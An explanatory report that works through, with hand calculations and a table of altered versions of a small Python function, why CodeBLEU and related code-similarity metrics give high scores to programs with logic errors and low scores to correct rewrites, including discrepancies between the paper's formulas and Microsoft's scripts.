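# Why CodeBLEU and similar code similarity metrics miss logic errors in generated code

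## What similarity metrics measure and what a logic error is

Code similarity metrics are formulas that score a program by how closely it resembles another program. Researchers use them mainly to evaluate language models that write code. The model writes a program for a task, and this program is called the candidate. The metric compares the candidate's text with that of the reference, a program a person wrote for the same task that the researchers take as correct. The score is usually between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100, and a higher score should mean a better candidate. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced CodeBLEU, the best known metric made for code. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations.

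People score generated code with a formula because there is too much of it to read. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) drew on a collection of 396,240 programs, in which six models each wrote five solutions to each of 1,651 contest problems, in each of four programming languages and with each of two prompt styles. Spending one minute on each program would take more than three years of full-time work. Running tests is the obvious alternative, and that collection includes them, but many tasks have no tests, whereas a similarity metric needs only a reference solution.

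### Tokens, n-grams, trees and data flow

Two programs can resemble each other in several respects, and CodeBLEU combines a few of them. Two lines from inside a Python function are enough to show what they are:

```
v = max_value - min_value
return v
```

A token is the smallest unit of program text: a name, a number, a keyword or an operator. This program has seven tokens: `v`, `=`, `max_value`, `-`, `min_value`, `return` and `v` again. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The program contains six 2-grams, starting with `v =` and `= max_value`, and four 4-grams, starting with `v = max_value -`. The number of n-grams two programs share is a crude measure of how similar they are in wording and word order.

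An abstract syntax tree (AST) shows how the parts of a program nest grammatically. Python can print its own, and the Python documentation's *ast* page has many examples. Slightly simplified, the tree for the two lines is:

```
Assign
    target: v
    value: BinOp
        left: max_value
        op: Sub
        right: min_value
Return
    value: v
```

`BinOp` stands for an operation with two operands and `Sub` for subtraction. The tree is "abstract" because it omits details that don't affect the code's grammatical structure, so extra spaces or brackets around the subtraction would not change it.

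The data-flow graph discards more. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) used it to train a language model on code, and CodeBLEU adopted it. Each occurrence of a variable is a point in the graph, with an arrow to it from each variable that its value comes from. In the first line of the example, which is taken from *GraphCodeBERT*, arrows run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`. The second line adds an arrow from the first `v` to the `v` after `return`. Guo and colleagues wanted this information because variable names are unreliable. A reader learns nothing from the name `v`, but can learn something from the two variables that go into it. The graph omits operators, however, so it records that `v` depends on those two variables but not that the program subtracts one from the other.

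### What counts as a logic error

A logic error is a fault in a program that parses and runs but gives wrong results for some inputs. The University of Cape Town's course notes *Errors and exceptions* distinguish logic errors from syntax errors, which stop a program from starting, and runtime errors, which make it crash while running. Small changes to the first line of the example produce each kind. Suppose `max_value` is 10 and `min_value` is 3, so the right answer is 7.

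| First line | What happens | Kind of fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `v = max_value -` | Python prints an error message and runs nothing | Syntax error |
| `v = max_value - min_valu` | The program starts, then stops at an unknown name | Crash |
| `v = max_value + min_value` | The program returns 13 | Logic error |
| `v = 0 + max_value - min_value` | The program returns 7 | Poor style only |

A program with a logic error can still return the right answer for some inputs. If `min_value` is 0, the version with the plus sign returns the same result as the correct version, and a person who tried only that case would find nothing wrong. The same kind of mistake can also cause either a crash or a logic error. As the Cape Town notes point out, a misspelled name leads to a crash if no variable has that name and to a logic error if one does. The notes also list off-by-one mistakes, wrong indentation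 and mistakes in the order of operations as common sources of logic errors. Green Tea Press' *How to Think Like a Computer Scientist*, a textbook that calls these faults semantic errors, gives an example of an order-of-operations mistake in which a programmer who wants x divided by 2π types `x / 2 * math.pi` and gets x times π, divided by 2.

The computer's output doesn't show that a program has a logic error, so finding one requires knowing what the program should have done. This makes logic errors difficult for researchers as well as programmers. Nogueira and colleagues classified 52,669 programs that failed to compile and 34,057 that crashed, but they excluded wrong outputs because judging them requires reasoning about what the program was for.

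Logic errors were also the most common failure in two other recent studies of generated programs, both on contest problems. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 problems. When the models had to write a plan before the code, 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures were wrong answers, as were 80 of Claude's 115. Another 31 of Claude's failures were counted as compile errors, which Jha and Jha attributed to badly formatted output. They ran each program on at most three test cases, so some of the programs that passed probably contain logic errors too. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 83 problems with complete official test suites. Wrong answers were again the most common failure for nearly every model, although some stronger models, especially the Claude models, had a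 larger share of programs that ran too slowly.

A "wrong answer" can be anything from one mistaken operator to an algorithm that could never work, and these counts do not separate the two. When Hadhoud and colleagues gave the models an expert's written explanation of how to solve each problem, the average share of problems solved rose from 23.2% to 37.7%. This suggests that bad plans caused a good part of the failures, though many remained even with a good plan. The distinction matters for similarity metrics because a program built on the wrong algorithm will often look unlike the reference, so errors are harder for the metrics to detect in programs that closely resemble it.

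### How a translation metric came to grade code

The oldest part of CodeBLEU is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002 to grade machine translations rather than programs. They reasoned that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness by counting shared n-grams and penalizes candidates that are too short.

This was a sensible proxy for translation quality. A sentence that shares most of its phrases with a good translation usually conveys most of the meaning, and a human reader can work around an odd word. Dropping a "not" changes only one word and reverses the meaning, but researchers averaged BLEU over a large body of text, where a few misjudged sentences have little effect. They could also supply several human translations of the same sentence, so that a candidate could match any of several correct wordings.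 Ren and colleagues credit BLEU with speeding up translation research, because it let developers optimise their systems without waiting for people to read the output.

Researchers building code generators wanted the same convenience. They could already measure exact match, the share of candidates identical to the reference, but this was too strict. They could also run the candidate and reference on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Ren and colleagues thought this impractical as a general method because each programming language needs a separate set-up, with its own compiler and enough computing power. BLEU needs no compiler, tests or staff. It gives partial credit and works on fragments that can't run by themselves.

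Ren and colleagues criticized n-gram matching for "favoring candidates with high n-gram accuracy and serious logical errors". They also argued that code differs from natural language in ways a metric could use: it has few keywords, a tree structure, and unambiguous instructions. CodeBLEU is their attempt to keep BLEU's convenience and add comparisons of syntax trees and data flow.

The last of those differences is also a problem for the whole approach. A computer executes an unambiguous instruction exactly as written, with no reader to guess that a plus sign should have been a minus.

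### Two ways a score can mislead

A similarity metric can score a wrong program higher than a correct one, as two BLEU examples in Ren and colleagues' paper show. In the first, the reference computes the mean of an array and ends with `return y`, while the candidate ends with `return x`. The candidate is wrong, but BLEU gives it 95.47 out of 100. In the second, the candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable, but BLEU gives it 75.71 (the caption under the example prints 68.14). The two examples use different programs, so the size of the gap means little, but the correct candidate should still have scored higher.

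Dristi and Dwyer show both failures on a single task, checking whether a string is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. The reference compares each character with its mirror image and returns False at the first mismatch. One variant replaces `!=` with `==`, so it returns False at the first match. Another variant, which is correct, drops the loop and compares the string with its reverse. Dristi and Dwyer measured surface similarity, an average of how alike two programs are in their text and in their syntax trees. The broken variant scored 0.99 and the correct one 0.48.

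They also list functional similarity, the share of tested inputs on which two programs give the same output, as 0.00 for the broken variant and 1.00 for the correct one. The 0.00 must depend on the choice of inputs, because both the reference and the broken variant return False for "abc". The reference does so because "a" and "c" differ, and the variant because the middle letter matches itself. The variant is still useless as a palindrome check, since it returns False for "noon" and True for "ab".

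This report focuses on wrong programs with high scores, because a program with a logic error that scores 95 looks nearly perfect. Correct programs can get low scores for the same reason. The score measures how close a program is to one reference text, whereas correctness depends on what the program does. Many one-token changes would make any correct program wrong, and there are usually other correct programs that use a different method and look very different.

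### Correlation and other kinds of evidence

Examples like these prove that a metric can fail. To measure how well it does overall, researchers usually compute the correlation between its scores for a set of candidate programs and an independent measure of their quality, such as the share of tests each program passes. The correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to +1. A value near +1 means that higher scores go with better programs, a value near 0 means there is no such tendency, and a negative value means that higher scores go with worse programs.

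Three correlation coefficients are in common use. According to *Raiders of the Lost Correlation*, a guide for medical researchers, Pearson's measures how well a straight line describes the relation, and Spearman's measures any relation that steadily rises or steadily falls. Kendall's is the share of candidate pairs that both measurements put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In an example from *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*, a coefficient of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. A code metric with that coefficient would score the worse of two candidates higher one time in five.

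The correlation between a metric's scores and correctness depends on the mix of programs as much as on the metric, so a high coefficient can hide missed logic errors. Suppose a metric scores 100 candidates. Fifty are unfinished fragments that fail their tests, and each scores 20. Forty-five are correct and closely resemble the reference, and each scores 90. The last five have one wrong operator each and also score 90. The Pearson correlation between score and correctness is then about 0.90, which most people would call very strong, although the metric has missed all five logic errors.

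Averaging can inflate the correlation further. Some researchers average each code-generating system's scores, then correlate those averages with the systems' average quality. Correlations between group averages can be much higher than correlations between individual cases. With only two systems, the coefficient is always +1 or −1 unless they tie. A metric may therefore rank systems well but poorly predict whether an individual program is correct.

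Besides correlations, the evidence includes hand calculations and experiments with altered programs. Calculating a metric by hand gives the exact score for a given pair of programs, but it doesn't show how often a model writes such a program. The experiments are the clearest test of cause and effect. A researcher makes one change to a copy of a correct program, such as swapping an operator, and scores the altered copy, or mutant, against the original. Because nothing else differs, any drop in score is due to that fault. But the researcher chose the fault, and models may tend to make different ones.

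Model-generated code contains real faults in realistic proportions, and test results show whether each program passes. But a wrong program usually differs from the reference in many places, so a low similarity score may reflect different variable names or a different loop rather than the mistake. Tests also pass some programs that contain logic errors.

Programmers rate code on more than correctness. They may also consider how readable it is or how long it would take to repair. A rater could reasonably give four out of five to a program with one wrong operator, since fixing it takes seconds. Raters can also miss the error, and then a high metric score will match their rating.

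## How CodeBLEU computes its score

CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores, each of which compares the candidate with the reference in a different way:

```
CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted BLEU + γ · AST match + δ · data-flow match
```

Weighted BLEU counts shared n-grams as BLEU does, but gives keywords such as `return` more weight. The AST match compares syntax trees, and the data-flow match compares data-flow graphs. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1.

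CodeBLEU's formulas exist in two versions, one in the paper by Ren and colleagues and one in scripts. Microsoft, where six of the ten authors worked, released the scripts as part of CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models. Other projects copied them, and the code for Salesforce's *CodeT5* (2021), a language model that writes programs, contains a full set. The scripts differ from the paper in several places, and some of these differences change the score a good deal.

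An unofficial Python package called codebleu, which builds on the scripts, has a small example in its documentation on GitHub. The candidate is:

```
def add ( a , b ) :
 return a + b
```

The reference is:

```
def sum ( first , second ) :
 return second + first
```

Both functions add two numbers, and they share almost no names.

### BLEU

BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

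```
p_n = (candidate n-grams that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the candidate)
```

It computes this for n from 1 to 4. The candidate in the example has 12 tokens, which gives the following counts.

| n | N-grams in the candidate | Matches | Which ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 7 | `def`, `(`, `,`, `)`, `:`, `return`, `+` |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | `) :` and `: return` |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | `) : return` |
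| 4 | 9 | 0 | none |

Repeating one common token could inflate n-gram precision, so BLEU "clips" the matches by counting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The comments in the code give the example of a translation that consists of the word "the" seven times. The reference, "the cat is on the mat", contains "the" twice, so the precision is 2/7 instead of 7/7.

BLEU then combines the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which is their geometric mean. Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric mean is zero if any one of its terms is zero. The example has no matching 4-gram, so strictly its BLEU is 0. Short programs run into this often, and the scripts get around it by replacing a count of zero with 0.1:

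```
(7/12 · 2/11 · 1/10 · 0.1/9)^(1/4) = 0.104
```

The 0.1 is a convention. With 0.01 in its place the result would be 0.059.

One more factor is necessary because precision takes no account of what the candidate leaves out. A candidate consisting only of the line `return second + first` would have perfect precision. As Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* explains, the brevity penalty makes up for the lack of a recall term, meaning a measure of how much of the reference the candidate covers. If c is the candidate's length in tokens and r the reference's, then:

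```
BP = 1              if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)
```

A 12-token candidate loses 8% of its score to the brevity penalty against a 13-token reference and 74% against a 28-token one. Both programs in the example have 12 tokens, so the penalty is 1 and BLEU stays at 0.104, a very low score for a function that adds numbers correctly.

BLEU ignores where in the program an n-gram occurs, so moving a whole line changes only the few n-grams that cross its ends. It also gives no partial credit for similar tokens, so a wrong operator counts as one unmatched token, just as a renamed variable does.

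Layout can greatly affect the score because the scripts split the text into tokens at spaces. This is why the package's example has a space on each side of every bracket. If the candidate were the reference itself, typed in the usual way as `def sum(first, second):` followed by `return second + first`, its first line would contain the tokens `sum(first,` and `second):`. These match nothing in the reference, and BLEU would fall from 1 to 0.21. Researchers can avoid this by separating the tokens beforehand or by giving the package a tokenizer.

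When the scripts score a batch of programs, they add up the matches and the totals over the whole batch before dividing. Long programs therefore count for more than short ones, and the result is not the average of the individual scores. The code's comments include a two-sentence translation example where this method gives 0.592 and averaging the sentence scores gives 0.622.

### Weighted BLEU

Because programming languages have few keywords, Ren and colleagues gave each keyword five times the weight of any other token. Microsoft's main script uses a weight of 1 for keywords and 0.2 for other tokens.

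The reference in the example contains two keywords, `def` and `return`, and ten other tokens, so its total weight is 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4. The candidate matches both keywords and five of the other tokens, for a weight of 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3. The weighted share of matched tokens is 3/4 = 0.75, compared with 7/12 ≈ 0.58 without the weights.

CodeBLEU uses a separate keyword list for each language. The Java and C# lists contain no operator symbols, so a `+` gets the low weight. The C# list includes `true`, `false` and `null`, but the Java list omits them, so getting one of these words wrong lowers the score more in C# than in Java.

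According to the paper, this component uses single tokens only, which would make it 0.75 here. The scripts do something else. They apply the keyword weights to single tokens, but then take the geometric mean with the ordinary, unweighted matches for n from 2 to 4:

```
(0.75 · 2/11 · 1/10 · 0.1/9)^(1/4) = 0.111
```

The paper's numbers seem to come from the scripts' version. In its second example, which renames a local variable, the Java function has 34 tokens, including six keywords and three occurrences of the renamed variable. Single-token weighting would give (58 − 3)/58, or 94.8 on the 100-point scale. The paper reports 76.46, which matches the four-order calculation. With the printed formula, CodeBLEU for that correct program would have been 92.6 instead of 88.04.

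In the scripts' version, weighted BLEU nearly duplicates BLEU. When the two programs are equally long, the two scores share three of their four factors, and taking the fourth root reduces the effect of the one that differs, the single-token share. In the add/sum example, the keyword weights raise that share by 29% but the weighted BLEU score by only 6%.

The scripts also divide by the number of n-grams in the reference, whereas the paper divides by the number in the candidate. This changes the measure from precision to recall, so a candidate that leaves things out loses credit even without a brevity penalty. The brevity penalty in this part of the code doesn't work. It should compare the candidate's length with the reference's, but the code stores each reference as a pair, the tokens and their weights, and measures the length of that pair, which is always 2. The penalty therefore has no effect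 on any candidate of two or more tokens.

### AST match

For the syntax trees, CodeBLEU relies on tree-sitter, a parser library that covers many languages. It takes every subtree of the reference, meaning a construct together with everything inside it, and looks for the same subtree in the candidate:

```
AST match = (reference subtrees found in the candidate) / (all subtrees in the reference)
```

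Ren and colleagues wanted to compare structure and not naming, so they left out the leaves of the tree, where the names are. The script, as Microsoft released it, gets much the same effect by writing each subtree as a string of construct types. Both `a + b` and `second + first` become:

```
(binary_operator left: (identifier) right: (identifier))
```

The AST comparison omits the names and the plus sign. The reference has six subtrees: the whole file, the function, its parameter list, its body, the return statement and the addition. The candidate has the same six, so its AST match is 6/6, or 1.

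The string still records the type of each leaf. If the candidate ended in `return a + 1`, its string would contain `(integer)` in place of the second `(identifier)`. That would change the addition and every construct that encloses it, so only the parameter list would match and the score would be 1/6. Harmless changes can lower the score for the same reason. Tree-sitter keeps a node for parentheses, which Python's own syntax trees drop, so `return ( a + b )` would match only the parameter list and the addition and score 2/6.

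The paper's formula clips subtree matches the way BLEU clips n-grams, but the script only checks whether each reference subtree occurs anywhere in the candidate. For example, a reference might have three lines, `x = a`, `y = b` and `z = c`, and a candidate only the first. The reference's seven subtrees are the file, three statements and the three assignments inside them. With names removed, the three statements are identical, and so are the three assignments, so the candidate matches six of the seven subtrees and scores 0.86. With clipping, it would score 2/7, or 0.29.

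Before parsing, the scripts also remove comments using Java's rules, whatever the language. Those rules treat `//` as the start of a comment, but in Python it is whole-number division. `return total // 2` therefore becomes `return total`, and a candidate that divides by 3 looks the same as one that divides by 2. Microsoft's main script makes this worse because it expects each program on a single line of a file, so everything after the first `//` in a Python program is left out of both the AST match and the data-flow match.

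### Data-flow match

Ren and colleagues describe weighted BLEU and the AST match as measures of grammatical correctness, and the data-flow match as the measure of logical correctness. In their `return x` example, the AST match score is 100, but the data flow differs from the reference's because the returned value comes from a different variable.

The calculation has three steps. The code first lists the arrows of the data-flow graph as "comes from" relations. It then renames the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, in order of appearance, and drops their positions in the program. Finally it counts matches:

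```
data-flow match = (reference relations found in the candidate) / (all relations in the reference)
```

The candidate `add` has four relations. The parameters `a` and `b` come from nothing inside the function, and the `a` and `b` in the last line come from those parameters. After renaming, the list is:

```
var_0 comes from nothing
var_1 comes from nothing
var_0 comes from var_0
var_1 comes from var_1
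```

The reference yields the same four relations, with the last two reversed because it returns `second + first`. The comparison ignores position, so all four match and the score is 1. The list has no constants and, like any data-flow graph, no operators, so it doesn't show that the function adds its arguments.

This part of Microsoft's code does clip matches, by deleting each relation from the candidate's list once it has matched. Because the renaming numbers variables across the whole program, one extra variable near the start of the candidate changes the number of every later variable, and relations that are otherwise the same may no longer match. A correct program with a helper variable can therefore lose much of its data-flow score.

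If no reference in the batch contains data flow, the denominator of the data-flow score is zero. The script then prints a warning with a suggestion to ignore the score, and returns 0. The main script still includes that 0 in the average, so with equal weights even an exact copy of such a reference can score at most 0.75. Because the check covers the whole batch, a reference without variables doesn't lower the data-flow score when graded with others that have data flow, but it gets a 0 when graded alone. The code also treats a failure to extract the data flow as an empty list and raises no error, so a parsing problem can produce the same 0.

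### Combining the four scores

The scripts set all four weights to 0.25 by default, and Ren and colleagues used equal weights in their worked examples. They then compared seven settings, ranging from 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, and recommended the last because its scores agreed best overall with programmers' ratings. The text components make up half of the score under the default weights and a fifth under the recommended ones. Because the scripts kept the default, two papers that both report "CodeBLEU" may have used different weights.

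The first worked example in the CodeBLEU paper shows how the score's components respond to a program with several faults. The program converts its result to the wrong type, uses an undeclared variable `c` instead of `d`, writes `0.0` instead of `0`, and lacks its closing brace.

| Component | Score | Calculation or cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 75.43 | Four small differences in the text |
| Weighted BLEU | 74.91 | `float` in place of the keyword `int` |
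| AST match | 61.90 | 13 of 21 subtrees found |
| Data-flow match | 66.67 | 2 of 3 relations found |
| CodeBLEU | 69.73 | Average of the four |

CodeBLEU is lower than BLEU here, as its designers intended, but the program still gets almost 70 out of 100 even though it cannot compile. No component can set the total to zero.

In the scripts, weighted BLEU, the AST match and the data-flow match all divide by totals from the reference. Only plain BLEU directly penalizes a candidate for code that isn't in the reference. An extra statement can still lower the other scores by changing the constructs around it or shifting the variable numbers.

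BLEU gives full credit for matching any one of several references, but the same three components add up the totals over all the references, so a candidate identical to one loses points for not also resembling the others. This can't happen in Microsoft's main script, because a faulty check stops the script whenever there is more than one reference file, but it can happen in the codebleu package, which accepts several references per candidate.

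The score for the add/sum example depends on these choices. In May 2024 the package's documentation listed it as 0.554. Version 0.8.0 of the package, released on 14 November 2026 and still an unofficial implementation of Ren and colleagues' metric, gives 0.714 for the same two functions. The whole difference comes from weighted BLEU, whose value now matches the result of the paper's single-token formula. The recommended weights raise both scores.

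| | May 2024 | Version 0.8.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Weighted BLEU | 0.111 | 0.750 |
| AST match | 1 | 1 |
| Data-flow match | 1 | 1 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.822 | 0.885 |

According to the documentation for version 0.8.0, updates to the tree-sitter grammars can also change scores, so users should record the version numbers with their results. The previous release of this CodeBLEU implementation came out on 30 May 2024 and, according to package records, was still the latest in mid-May 2026. Results from studies that used the package in those two years are therefore not directly comparable with results from version 0.8.0.

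None of the totals in the table depends on whether the two functions do the same thing. The functions return the same results for numbers, but Python also uses `+` to join strings, where order matters. Given "ab" and "cd", `add` returns "abcd" and `sum` returns "cdab". If the reference ended in `return first + second` instead, the functions would also return the same results for strings, but all four components would keep the same values.

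## What the formulas predict for a program with one wrong operator

One wrong operator is about the smallest logic error a program can contain, so we can calculate its exact effect on the score by hand from CodeBLEU's formulas. The score depends on the program's length and the position of the mistake, but not on how the mistake affects the output.

### The cost of one wrong token

Take a reference of N tokens and a candidate that differs from it in one token, somewhere in the middle. An n-gram matches only if all its tokens match, so the wrong token spoils every n-gram that contains it: one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. A program of N tokens has N − n + 1 n-grams of order n, which gives these precisions:

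```
p_1 = (N − 1)/N
p_2 = (N − 3)/(N − 1)
p_3 = (N − 5)/(N − 2)
p_4 = (N − 7)/(N − 3)
```

The two programs are equally long, so the brevity penalty is 1. When the four precisions are multiplied, N − 1 and N − 3 cancel:

```
BLEU = [ (N − 5)(N − 7) / (N(N − 2)) ]^(1/4)  ≈  1 − 2.5/N
```

The 2.5 is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each n-gram precision is about 1 − n/N, and the geometric mean of four numbers close to 1 nearly equals their ordinary average.

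| Tokens in the program | Exact BLEU | 1 − 2.5/N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| 28 | 0.903 | 0.911 |
| 100 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| 300 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

The longer the program, the cheaper the mistake. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, give average lengths for two collections of Java programs: 172 tokens for solutions to introductory exercises and 1,085 for contest entries. One wrong operator would leave BLEU at 0.985 in the first case and 0.998 in the second. (If their tokens include pieces of names, the true lengths are somewhat shorter, but the scores would still be very high.)

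A mistake near either end of the program lowers BLEU even less. The last token belongs to only one n-gram of each order, so getting it wrong gives a BLEU of (1 − 4/N)^(1/4), or about 1 − 1/N. Mistakes that are well apart lower the score by about 2.5/N each, and these losses add up. Harmless changes lower it in the same way, so renaming a variable used four times in a correct program lowers BLEU about as much as four wrong operators.

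Because Microsoft's scripts split the text at spaces, N also depends on the spacing in the code. The evaluation framework *CFCEval* (2025) splits the text differently for this reason.

### A worked example

The following function counts the elements of a list that are below a limit. It has 28 tokens.

```
def count_below ( xs , limit ) :
    n = 0
    for x in xs :
        if x < limit :
            n = n + 1
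    return n
```

Suppose the candidate is identical except that it has `<=` in place of `<`. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a limit of 4, the reference returns 3 and the candidate returns 4. The candidate goes wrong only when an element equals the limit. Its BLEU score is:

```
(27/28 · 25/27 · 23/26 · 21/25)^(1/4) = 0.903
```

For weighted BLEU, the reference has five keywords (`def`, `for`, `in`, `if` and `return`) and 23 other tokens, for a total weight of 5 + 23 × 0.2 = 9.6. The missing `<` has a weight of 0.2, so the version in the scripts gives:

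```
(9.4/9.6 · 25/27 · 23/26 · 21/25)^(1/4) = 0.906
```

The AST match and the data-flow match are both 1, so CodeBLEU with equal weights is (0.903 + 0.906 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.952. This is higher than BLEU alone, although Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to penalize logic errors more than BLEU does. Their recommended weights raise the score further, to 0.981. For any program with one wrong operator in the middle, CodeBLEU is about 1 − 1.25/N with equal weights and about 1 − 0.5/N with the recommended ones. Moving weight from the two BLEU terms to the AST and data-flow matches removes 60% of an already small penalty. If weighted BLEU uses single tokens only, as in the paper's formula, the two scores are 0.970 and 0.988.

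Replacing `<` with `>` is a much worse mistake. The function then counts the elements above the limit, so it returns 1 instead of 3 here and is wrong for most lists. But all four components have the same values as before, and so does CodeBLEU.

A correct program can do far worse. Python counts a true comparison as 1 when it adds up a list, so a programmer could also write:

```
def count_below ( xs , limit ) :
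    return sum ( x < limit for x in xs )
```

This version always returns the right number. Its BLEU is 0.36, partly because it is shorter than the reference, which triggers a brevity penalty that cuts the score by 38%. It contains only 2 of the reference's 15 subtrees and 4 of its 12 data-flow relations, and its CodeBLEU is 0.31. Even perfect subtree and data-flow scores would have raised its CodeBLEU to only 0.69.

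Much smaller correct changes also score below the version with the wrong operator, so the problem isn't limited to complete rewrites like this one, which a similarity metric arguably can't be expected to recognise. If the candidate keeps the loop and only renames `limit` to `cutoff`, CodeBLEU is 0.903. If it instead writes the comparison as `limit > x`, which means the same as `x < limit`, CodeBLEU is 0.922. The version with `<=` scores 0.952.

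### Why the tree and the data flow stay the same

Tree-sitter, the parser behind the AST match, creates a node for every token, including operators. According to Tree-sitter's *Using Parsers*, a node is "named" if the grammar names the construct and "anonymous" if the grammar lists it as a plain string. In the documentation's example of an if statement, the condition and the body are named, while the word `if` and the two brackets are anonymous. Operators are also anonymous, and the documentation uses `!=` to show how to search for an anonymous node. Parenthesized notation applies only to named nodes.

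Microsoft's script writes every subtree in that notation before comparing it. Both `x < limit` and `x <= limit` become:

```
(comparison_operator (identifier) (identifier))
```

The script also skips leaves when it lists the subtrees, so the operator doesn't appear as a separate item either. All 15 subtrees of the reference occur in the candidate. Swapping `and` for `or` doesn't change the tree, but some other logic errors do. For example, dropping a `not` changes it because Tree-sitter's Python grammar has a named construct for `not`.

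Adding the operators to the strings would be easy, but it would make the metric more sensitive to changed operators without making it any better at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. The changed comparison would no longer match, and neither would the six constructs that contain it: the if statement, the loop's body, the loop, the function's body, the function and the file. The AST match would drop from 1 to 8/15, or 0.53, and CodeBLEU from 0.952 to 0.835. The AST match of the correct version with `limit > x` would drop by the same amount, because that version also has a different operator in the same place.

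The data-flow match drops the operators at an earlier step. Microsoft's extraction code checks each leaf of the tree and returns nothing if the leaf's type is the same as its text. GNU's *Accessing Node Information*, a manual page on using tree-sitter in the Emacs editor, explains that the type of an anonymous node is just its text. The code therefore discards the leaf `<`, whose type is `<`, but keeps the leaf `limit`, whose type is `identifier`.

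Numbers also pass this test, since the type of `0` is `integer`. The relation for `n = 0` therefore first records that `n` comes from `0`. The renaming step then replaces `0` with a label such as `var_2`, as though it were a variable, so the relation no longer contains the value.

### Other kinds of error

The table below shows other common mistakes in the same function. The scores are calculated with the formulas in Microsoft's scripts and equal weights, assuming the parser receives the program with its line breaks. The second column shows what each version returns for the list 1 to 5 and a limit of 4, where the right answer is 3.

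| Change to the reference | Result | BLEU | Weighted BLEU | AST match | Data-flow match | CodeBLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator: `x <= limit` | 4 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 1 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Constant: `n = 2` at the start | 5 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 1 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Constant: `n = 1` at the start | 4 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.910 |
| Operand order: `limit < x` | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 |
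| Wrong variable: `return x` | 5 | 0.962 | 0.966 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.961 |
| Indentation: `return n` inside the loop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Missing `if x < limit :` | 5 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.533 | 0.250 | 0.584 |
| None: `limit` renamed to `cutoff` | 3 | 0.802 | 0.808 | 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
| None: `limit > x` | 3 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 1 | 1 | 0.922 |
| None: rewritten with `sum` | 3 | 0.360 | 0.396 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.306 |

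Six of the seven wrong programs score higher than the correct one that uses `cutoff`. The exception omits the condition and returns the length of the list. Omitting code generally lowers the score more than getting it wrong, because the candidate is shorter and the constructs around the gap have a different shape. Part of this drop is accidental. Without the condition, nothing in the function uses `limit`, so the script removes it from the data-flow list. That renumbers every later variable, and most of the relations no longer match.

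The two wrong constants affect the data-flow match differently. Starting the count at 2 has no effect, because the new constant receives the label that the old one had. Starting it at 1 leaves two of the twelve relations unmatched, because the program already contains a 1 in `n + 1` and the script gives equal numbers the same label. The drop is due to the repeated number, so the same off-by-one error would not lower the data-flow match in a program without the repeated 1.

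Operand order is similarly erratic. The data-flow match ignores the swap in `limit < x`, and it would also ignore a change from `return high - low` to `return low - high`. If the function first stores the result, as in this example, the outcome is different:

```
def spread ( high , low ) :
    v = high - low
    return v
```

For a Python assignment outside a loop, Microsoft's code lists the sources in the order they appear. Writing `v = low - high` therefore breaks one of the six relations, and the data-flow match falls to 0.83. If the function added the two numbers instead, swapping them would lower the match by the same amount, even though the sum would be unchanged.

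The AST match works best on the misplaced `return n`, which makes the function stop after the first element. Both text scores are 1 because splitting the text at spaces discards indentation. The AST match score drops because five of the constructs have changed shape, but CodeBLEU is still 0.917.

Because BLEU ignores position, it can also miss larger mistakes. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a reference made up of the phrases "A B C D" and two candidates, "A B E C D" and "C D E A B". Both candidates share the same n-grams with the reference, so they get the same score. If "A B" opens a file, "E" reads it and "C D" closes it, the second candidate tries to read a file that isn't open.

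### What the data-flow match gets right

The strongest argument for including data flow in CodeBLEU is Ren and colleagues' program for the mean of an array, which has `return x` in place of `return y`. With one wrong token out of 50 to 60, BLEU is still about the 95.47 they report. The AST match is 100, because both lines have the form "return a name". An AST match that compared names would detect the error, but it would also penalize every renamed variable. Returning the wrong variable moves an arrow in the data-flow graph, which consistent renaming leaves unchanged.

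This is an advantage because mixing up two variables is an easy mistake and hard to detect from the program's words or structure. But the data-flow match detects a mistake only if it changes where a value comes from. If the candidate had returned the right variable but multiplied by the number of elements instead of dividing by it, each value would still have come from the same variables, and the data-flow match would have been perfect.

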